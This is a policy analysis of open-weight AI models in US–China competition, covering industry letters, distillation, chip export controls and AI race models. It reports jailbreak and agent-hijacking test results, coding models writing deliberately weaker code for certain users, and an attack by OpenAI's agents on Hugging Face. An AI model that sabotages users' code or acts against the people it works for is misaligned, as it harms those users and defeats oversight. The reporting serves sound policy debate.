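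Developers moved towards Chinese models anyway. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It also reports that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to peaks of nearly 30% in 2025. These figures probably overstate China's share of all AI use, because both services attract developers who compare models, and neither counts people who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. They are a better guide to what people choose when they want an open model.

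Price explains much of this. Any company with servers can offer a published model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Chinese developers are also more generous with licences. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models carry one of two very permissive licences, against 29% of American ones.

In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It nearly matched the best American models and unsettled Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The White House and Congress were soon considering proposals to ban or severely limit models like it, according to Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*.

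A ban could forbid American companies to publish open weights, or it could forbid them to use Chinese ones. The first would remove the American competitors to Kimi and Qwen. The second would leave American companies free to publish and might bring them customers. People on both sides of the dispute often wrote about "open weights" without specifying which ban they meant.

### The July letter

The industry replied with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Nvidia and 24 other companies and groups initially signed it. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, according to a later copy on Microsoft's website. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban, and thought it reasonable to worry about one after Washington's action against Fable 5 in June.

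The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

The letter does not mention China, and its arguments support the freedom to publish American models much better than the freedom to use Chinese ones. Its signatories hope that open weights will strengthen American sovereignty, for example, but it is hard to see how a startup building its product on Qwen would do that. They could answer that a downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing does later, and that the startup depends on Alibaba only for the next version. Fortune (2026) noted that Xi Jinping was making a similar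 case against restrictions at the time.

When the letter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined. Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter commits nobody to publishing anything. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks AI had more at stake, because they can all sell access to Chinese open models and a ban on using those models would end that business.

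### Why Anthropic did not sign

Amodei explained his position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the letter about access to AI and customers' control over it, but he disagreed about safety. The signatories expect wide access to help defenders and produce better safeguards, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and delivering a defence takes years even when a government hurries.

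Both may be right, but about different dangers. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, so a model that finds flaws can help the company as much as the attacker. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly.

Amodei proposed stricter chip controls, action against the copying of American models, and mandatory testing. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to undergo tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and misalignment before release. He would use the results to judge whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

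Amodei's call for testing is closer to a ban than it sounds. Testing achieves little unless developers must fix or withhold models that fail, and Amodei does not say what should happen to those models. As with SB 1047, a rule that applies equally to open and closed models could still block the most capable open ones, because they would presumably have to pass with their safeguards removed. Blocking a model may well be right if it helps people make weapons. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Amodei's worries about cyberattacks credible, but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

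Amodei admits that the tests would have to be global, with China's participation. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. American plans have so far relied on developers the US government can influence. In June the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The White House's August testing framework reportedly leaves out Chinese open-weight models. Officials can still download and test those models, but only after release.

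### Training on Claude's answers

Anthropic's other complaint is about distillation. In the cases it objects to, a company opens accounts with a service such as Claude, sends it a huge number of questions, and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The company's model gains some of Claude's abilities without the company having Claude's weights.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had carried out the "largest known distillation attack" against it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI company isnt advocating for ban*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September the National Security Agency and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms, according to the Manhattan Institute. Several official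 bodies take the problem seriously, but outsiders can't easily check the claims about particular companies. The best evidence would be Anthropic's records of how Claude was used and by whom, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in what those records show.

The letter's signatories defend distillation as an ordinary technique and object only to unlawful uses of it. They want targeted legal and commercial rules, as does Amodei. A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, targets foreign adversaries "extracting key technical features" of closed American models, according to its official title. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April, a week after its introduction, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

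Even if every accusation is true, a ban on open weights would be an odd response, because a company can distill Claude without releasing the resulting model. The accusations are more relevant to how long Chinese models will stay close behind American ones. Amodei believes distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If he is right, effective action against distillation would widen the gap, and open models would take longer to acquire each new dangerous ability.

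### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long open models take to match closed models' scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse-engineering code and breaking into web applications. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, Hedlin reports. The figure for 2025 was six to ten months, according to the Manhattan Institute.

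Hindustan Times cites a third number, the 2.7% performance gap between the top American and Chinese models reported in Stanford's *AI Index Report*. This gap is a difference in scores, so converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

Estimates of how many months open models trail closed ones could be too low or too high. Laboratories use their best models internally before selling them, so the true lead may be longer. Distilled models may also do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. But the estimates are averages, and an open model could catch up on a dangerous ability before it catches up on others. If the British estimate is right, officials have four to seven months between seeing a new hacking ability in a closed model and finding something similar free to download.

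### How well the safeguards hold

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025. When testers sent overtly malicious requests using common jailbreaks (wordings that get around a refusal), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents by making them follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. They succeeded on average 12 times as often with agents built on DeepSeek as with agents built on two closed American models. However, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so publishing a model's weights does not by itself make it easy to hijack.

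The Manhattan Institute suggests that China may have deliberately made its models easy to jailbreak. Spending less on safety training would explain the weakness just as well.

These tests are more informative about some threats than others. A business that builds a customer-service agent on an open model needs the model to resist hijacking, so the choice between DeepSeek and gpt-oss matters a lot. A criminal with some skill does not need a jailbreak, because he can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. For that threat, an American open model may be no safer than an equally capable Chinese one, and persuading the world to switch would not reduce this kind of misuse much.

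There is better evidence for a danger specific to Chinese models. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned a subject such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if the subject had nothing to do with the task. In June 2026 the contractor Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code after learning that the user worked for the US government. Nobody has published evidence that the Chinese state planted this behavior. The user's code is insecure whether the cause is sabotage or an unintended effect of training, which would make it misalignment. Despite its finding, CrowdStrike signed the July letter.

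### The attack on Hugging Face as an argument

People on several sides used the July attack by OpenAI's agents in their arguments. The letter, which came out three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, does not name the incident but warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* noted that Amodei's statement linked to a news report about the attack without naming OpenAI. The Manhattan Institute emphasized that Hugging Face had to switch from a closed American model to an open Chinese one.

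The episode shows that defenders sometimes need a capable model that will not refuse their requests. They could use an open-weight model, or closed laboratories could give vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. But the attack is poor evidence that closed models are more dangerous than open ones, since OpenAI could at least act against its own agents.

Members of Congress used the attack to argue for shutdown powers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. But it covers a system only if it cost over $100 million to train and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the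 previous year. A model that its maker gives away could easily fall below the revenue threshold. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, where the Hugging Face attack began.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

On 1 September, a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which responds to Chinese open models by promoting American ones and publicizing the risks of foreign ones. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would identify and address whatever keeps people from adopting American open models. It would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards, help with weapons, and risks to personal data and supply chains, and publish the results with a comparison of their cost and performance to those of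 American models. Evans's office does not mention a ban.

*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused Congress of double standards. The newspaper is hardly impartial, but it has a point about method, because if the department looks for misuse risks only in Chinese models, it cannot tell which risks come from China and which come from publishing weights. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with gpt-oss was useful because it included an open American model.

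Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what they will do about AI. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats in January.

### Bans and delays

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban on using Chinese models would be easiest to enforce against large, law-abiding companies, which are the least likely to attack anyone. It would also need a rule for derivatives. Qwen alone has 151,448 of them on Hugging Face, and some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese models. Including derivatives in the ban would restrict those American releases, while exempting them would let users get around the ban with a little fine-tuning.

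A narrower ban makes more sense. It could cover federal agencies and the operators of water and power systems, because Chinese models might have hidden flaws, and few of these users would try to evade it. They would still need good open models from elsewhere, or have to rent closed ones.

Forbidding American companies to publish weights would be worse. Foreign businesses and governments would have to choose between Chinese weights they can keep and American models they can only rent, and they might well prefer Chinese models such as Qwen because access to a rented model can be withdrawn. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide because the Commerce Department now required a licence for foreign users and the company could not tell which users were foreign (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

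Delaying publication is a milder option, but the measured gap limits what it can achieve. Suppose an American laboratory builds an open model as good at hacking as the best closed ones and holds back the weights for a year. On the British estimate, a Chinese open model would match it after four to seven months, so the last five to eight months of the delay would not keep the ability from anyone. A delay of about four months would avoid those wasted months and give software companies time to fix the flaws the model can find. It would help much less with biological weapons if, as Amodei argues, the defences take years. If the American model is already weaker than Kimi K3, delaying it only loses users to Moonshot.

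### Controls on hosting

Governments could instead regulate the companies that distribute open models or run them for customers. A download site might have to remove a dangerous model, and a cloud company might have to filter requests and watch for suspicious use. This approach would reach many users, because the largest open models need specialised hardware that most people rent. Khawam similarly thinks export controls can work against open models only at the right chokepoints.

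Controls on hosts would miss many users. Some capable models, as Hedlin notes, are small enough to run on a personal device, where no host sees what they do. Well-funded attackers and foreign states have their own servers, and other people can get the weights through file-sharing or use a host in another country. The controls would mostly affect the customers who still depend on regulated hosts, including legitimate ones. If every host had to apply the kind of cyber filter that stopped Hugging Face's investigators, defenders without their own hardware would lose the alternative that worked.

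Filtering also makes open models less of a check on concentrated power. Customers could still choose among many hosts, but the same officials would hold every host to rules on what a model may do.

### Scheduled releases in exchange for antitrust protection

The leading laboratories want to cooperate against security threats, including distillation, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. They have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect such cooperation from antitrust liability. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked each one for risk. Developers could then plan around American models, whose releases so far have been voluntary and irregular.

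This is the only remedy that tries to beat the Chinese models on quality. It would not reduce misuse, since Qwen and Kimi would remain available, but it might add little to it, because evaluators could compare each American model with what people can already download.

The difficulty is choosing which models to release. The institute admits that the range is narrow, because the models must be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. Chinese open models have been measured at four to seven months behind the frontier. If that is right, a laboratory that publishes its year-old model is offering something worse than Kimi. To compete, it must publish a more recent model, which is more likely to fail the risk evaluation and which it has the strongest commercial reasons to keep. Laboratories already hold back even their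 older models, partly because they fear distillation.

The laboratories could also decline the deal if they found its conditions too demanding, and keep cooperating only as far as the law already allows. If they accepted, the largest American AI companies would be allowed to work more closely together. Congress would have to make sure that they shared information about attacks and stolen models, and did not use the same meetings to fix prices or agree on how good the open versions should be.

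## How US chip export controls work and what they are for

The US government can make it harder for a Chinese company to get the chips to train its next AI model, though it cannot stop the company from publishing the models it already has. Since October 2022, sellers have needed an export licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, changed the criteria for which chips need a licence a year later, because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just outside the original ones. BIS justified both rules mainly by the threat from China's military. Other officials and outside supporters had further aims, some much harder to achieve than others.

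### The legal machinery

The United States controls chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's statement of policy, in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), allows export controls only as far as necessary and after full consideration of their effect on the American economy. The permitted purposes include keeping goods out of weapons programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure, preserving American military superiority, and protecting human rights. Congress also warned in the Act that unilateral controls are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere.

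The basic tool is the Commerce Control List, which describes goods, software and technology by their technical properties. A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted country must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave AI chips their own entry, 3A090, and set a presumption of denial for most applications to send them to China. BIS refuses these applications by default, but an applicant can still succeed by overcoming that presumption.

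The Entity List restricts exports to particular customers. A committee of officials from several departments can add a foreign organisation by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. To add an organisation, the committee needs specific facts suggesting that it acts, or may come to act, against American security or foreign policy. One listed organisation, the National University of Defense Technology, had used American processors in supercomputers that US officials believed served China's nuclear weapons work. In 2022 BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including seven national supercomputing centres and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

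End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. A seller that knows its product will help a Chinese factory make advanced chips needs a licence, even if it could otherwise ship the product freely. The rule's weakness is that it depends on what the seller knows. A distributor may not have a final customer yet, or may lie about who the customer is, and BIS can only advise sellers to ask for written assurances.

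Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so controls that covered only exports from the United States would achieve little. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US law to some goods made abroad. It covers a foreign-made AI chip bound for China if the chip, or the major equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools or software, so a Taiwanese manufacturer needs the US government's permission to send such a chip to China, even if the chip never passes through the United States.

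### The 2022 test and how Nvidia got around it

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if its processing power reached a threshold of 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

BIS now calls the measure of processing power total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, hence the 2. Nvidia's published speeds already count both, so for its H100 chip, which performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the calculation is

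TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same result. Multiplying by the bit length therefore makes speeds at different precisions comparable. If the results differ between precisions, the highest one counts. The calculation excludes the extra speed a chip can get by skipping zeros, a feature that lets Nvidia advertise figures twice as high.

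The H100 had more than three times the processing threshold. Its predecessor, the A100, was only just over, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which had the same processing performance as the originals but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. It could sell both to China without a licence.

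The link condition made sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave chips idle. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, and 400 gigabytes per second is still fast. By October 2023, BIS had concluded that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

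### The 2023 test and the room it left

The new test, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), no longer considers link speed, as the National Law Review noted. A TPP of 4,800 is now enough on its own to put a data-centre chip under control, which caught the A800 and H800 at once. To stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several weaker ones, BIS added a second measure:

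performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needs a licence if its performance density is 5.92 or more. There is also a lower tier, for chips with either

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
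- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A seller can send lower-tier chips to China after notifying BIS, which has 25 days to object.

These numbers leave a gap just below a TPP of 2,400. A chip there avoids both tiers if its density is under 3.2, meaning it is slow for its size. This requires a die of about 750 square millimetres or more, which is close to the largest a lithography machine can print in one piece. Nvidia's H20 fits this gap, with a die as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, but a TPP of only 2,368. The table applies both tests to Nvidia's published speeds and the reported die sizes.

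| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing power, so the second rule was much stricter than the first. But neither rule covered how fast a chip reads its own memory, which the H20 does faster than the H100, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can produce text. The 2023 test therefore restricted training more than it restricted running a finished model, and the H20 did not need a licence until a separate decision in 2025.

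BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, because it had read reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It would normally approve sales to most of these countries, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

### Why the controls include chipmaking equipment

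A ban on selling chips works only as long as the buyer cannot make its own. So in 2022 BIS wanted to make it harder for China to buy or produce powerful chips with military uses, according to its announcement, quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022).

The 2022 rule put certain chipmaking machines on the control list and restricted supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory. It also required Americans to get a licence before they serviced equipment or otherwise helped at such a factory, even if everything they handled was foreign. The service restriction matters because chipmaking machines need constant expert maintenance. The US government reviewed licence applications more leniently for factories in China that belong to companies from the US or allied countries.

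A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment controls. According to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), BIS said the newly listed machines were, with few exceptions, useful only for making processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or with non-planar transistors. China could therefore keep buying equipment for the older chips that go into cars and appliances. In December 2024, BIS added 24 more types of equipment to the controls, along with the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

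The equipment controls depend on allies more than the chip controls do, because the United States does not make every essential chipmaking machine. Japan and the Netherlands, home to other leading toolmakers, introduced restrictions in 2023. Huawei's growing shipments show that the controls have not stopped Chinese production, but nobody can observe how many chips the company would have made without them, or how good those chips would have been.

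### Which aims the government gave

Both rules put military use first. In 2022 BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and guide autonomous systems. In 2023 it focused more directly on frontier AI models and added cyberattacks to a list of feared uses that also included target recognition and missile guidance. BIS said it restricted the whole country instead of just its army because of "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. A seller's promise that the buyer is a civilian gives little assurance if any civilian buyer may pass on a chip or what it learns from one.

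Preventing repression was also an official aim. In the 2022 rule, the US government accused China of using AI surveillance "without regard for basic human rights", and Congress had made protecting human rights one of the purposes of the 2018 Act.

The aim of keeping a lead came mainly from the White House. Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave up the "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For technologies such as advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called this a major change, because earlier controls had depended on whether a particular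 technology had a likely military use or would take away America's advantage.

Sullivan described the policy more modestly in October, after the rule came out. According to the NZ Herald, he spoke of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. This is compatible with seeking a lead "as large as possible" in those few technologies, but that goal doesn't define when China is far enough behind. In the BIS rules, by contrast, American technological leadership appears mostly as something that badly designed controls could damage. Companies had warned BIS that foreign manufacturers might design American parts out of their products and that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap.

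Some supporters of the controls, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, argue that a comfortable lead would give American laboratories time to develop AI more carefully. Neither rule gives this as an aim. BIS worried about how China's government would use working models, whereas these supporters also worry that models might not do what anyone intended.

### How much computing power each country has

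Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, this means dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The unit ignores memory speed, so it understates how well an H20 runs a trained model.

Epoch AI put the world's total AI computing power at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based on data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States about 75% of frontier AI computing power and China 15%. Applied to the world total, those shares come to roughly 11 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 2 million for China.

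Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. That again implies a total of about 2 million, but the two estimates are not independent because both rely on Epoch AI. If the estimate for the remaining chips is right, the smuggling range alone would put China's total between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. Chinese firms can also use chips they rent abroad.

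For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million in 2025. All these figures are already becoming outdated. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025, and the estimates predate Huawei's 2026 shipments and the licensed sales of Nvidia's H200.

### What the controls would have to achieve

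Keeping AI from China's military would require a nearly complete ban, because the government can give its army first claim on the country's chips. One percent of a national stock of 2 million H100-equivalents would be 20,000. These would perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 15 days if they ran at 40% of peak speed and worked together as well as H100s do. A national shortage can still limit projects that need far more computing power, or force the army to take chips from companies that would have used them well.

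To prevent cyberattacks, the controls would have to stop Chinese companies from training capable models and Chinese hackers from running them. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and hackers can download open weights. But the controls could plausibly delay each new hacking ability, which helps if software companies use the delay to fix the flaws that ability would exploit.

Of the export controls' aims, limits on chip performance do least to prevent repression. Facial recognition and message filtering can run on chips far below the thresholds, and the 2023 rule exempts weaker chips that are not meant for data centres. The Entity List works better because it can also cut a surveillance company off from ordinary American goods, but this only helps if the company has no Chinese supplier.

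Preserving a lead is a more forgiving aim, because some smuggling matters little if America has five times as much computing power and keeps adding to it faster. The lead will not last, though, if China learns to make equally good chips in large numbers. Limiting China's power this way can also concentrate power in a few American companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and keeping chips from China gives these five an even larger share.

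For the chip controls to gain time for safety, they must preserve the American lead, and American developers must then give up part of it. A laboratory that is a year ahead of China gains no time for safety if it releases its next model as soon as it can. It may do so because another American laboratory is only a month behind, and the chip controls do not slow that competitor.

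## Whether chip controls slow the AI race or speed it up

Supporters of chip controls expect American laboratories to stay ahead of China's and to use part of that lead to proceed more cautiously. Critics expect the controls to make both countries hurry. Each view depends on several causal steps, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

### Two chains of cause and effect

The case for controls runs like this:

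1. The controls leave Chinese companies with fewer good chips.
2. With fewer chips, Chinese models fall further behind American ones.
3. A laboratory or government that is safely ahead can afford to spend longer on testing.
4. It chooses to do so.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China. If the two countries were nearly level instead, the company expects that AI developers would rush out new models without prudent testing and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

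The case against controls starts from the same policy and ends somewhere else:

1. China's leaders see the controls as an attempt to keep their country down.
2. They spend more on Chinese chips, and Chinese engineers learn to do more with fewer of them.
3. The gap between the models stays small, and China's chip supply passes out of American reach.
4. Both countries hurry, China because it feels threatened and the United States because its rival is close.

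Chinese officials talk as if the controls were hostile. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and asking Washington not to sell China powerful chips. China's commerce ministry called this "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models while admitting that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation. Both remarks appeared in the state newspaper Global Times, so they are better evidence of what the Chinese government wants foreigners to hear than of how it makes decisions.

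Both arguments can be partly right. Controls might widen the American lead and also make China more hostile, in which case we need to know which effect is larger.

### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this trade-off. It warns that in a race to build the first powerful AI, "each team is incentivised to finish first", by skimping on safety if it has to.

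In their model, every team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

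Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It therefore compares two expected values:

- overtaking the leader: s − Δ
- letting the leader win: s × (1 − e)

The second team stays out of the race as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so

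leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if that is smaller.

This formula is from Armstrong and colleagues. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The second team would get 0.3 from overtaking and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from staying out, so it has no reason to compete. The table adds three guesses about what chip controls might do.

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
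|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Controls cause no resentment | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Controls cause some resentment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Controls double the enmity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

So controls make the leader safer only if they increase its lead proportionally more than they increase enmity. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the lead or the enmity between the United States and China on the model's scale. But the formula shows how a policy can widen the lead and still leave everyone worse off.

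The second team's calculation depends on its own enmity toward the leading team. So if America leads, how careful its laboratories can be depends more on how much Beijing would hate to lose than on how Washington feels about Beijing.

The nearest rival may not be Chinese, though. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but if enmity varies, the same reasoning limits the leader's safety level to the lowest value of lead ÷ enmity among its rivals. Suppose China is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.8, and another American laboratory is only 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.2. Competition with China would limit the leader to a safety level of 0.375, but competition with the American laboratory would limit it to 0.25. Chip controls could then widen the gap with China without making the leader any safer, unless the American laboratories first agreed to slow down together.

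The model also leaves out a lot that matters for chip controls. Capability is fixed, so China cannot respond by building its own chips. The model assumes no uncertainty about how safe a system is, and teams go straight to their final choices instead of reacting to each other over several years. It omits misuse, because disaster comes only from the winner's lack of precautions. Concentration of power enters only as enmity, the losers' dislike of the result. Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, which excludes a government that would rather risk catastrophe than see its rival win.

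### What later models add

In some later models, the race unfolds over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safety precautions lower a developer's payoff and slow it down, and the risk falls only on developers that skip them. That assumption fits a product failure better than a loss of control, which would also harm careful developers.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. It also analyses how likely disaster must be in the game before safety becomes the better choice. In the simplest version, each of two players is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players get 59 points each. An unsafe player facing a safe one gets 121.6 if it avoids disaster, and the safe one gets 5.4. Two unsafe players who avoid disaster get 68 each. If an unsafe player's chance of disaster is below about 51%, the only stable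 outcome is that both are unsafe. Above about 92%, the only stable outcome is that both are safe. Between those thresholds, either outcome can persist, because each player does best by copying the other.

Chip controls are meant to make China fall behind. If real laboratories behave like the players in that experiment, falling behind would lead Chinese laboratories to take more risks with safety. This would be harmless in the Armstrong model, where only the winner's safety matters, but in reality a laboratory that is behind can still release a dangerous model.

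A country may fear losing the race because of the advantage the winner would gain, as well as because of hostility. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race or observe a moratorium. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The formula looks like the one for enmity, but W depends on what victory brings, so friendlier diplomacy would not reduce it. Amodei has written that a temporary American lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If Beijing believes him, it has a stronger reason to hurry, however Washington describes its policy.

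Sharing the gains would weaken that reason. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the Armstrong model by having developers promise to share an enormous windfall. Amodei says that everyone should benefit from AI's advances in science and medicine, and that the controls are meant only to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. A promise to share those benefits might offset some of the resentment if Beijing trusted it.

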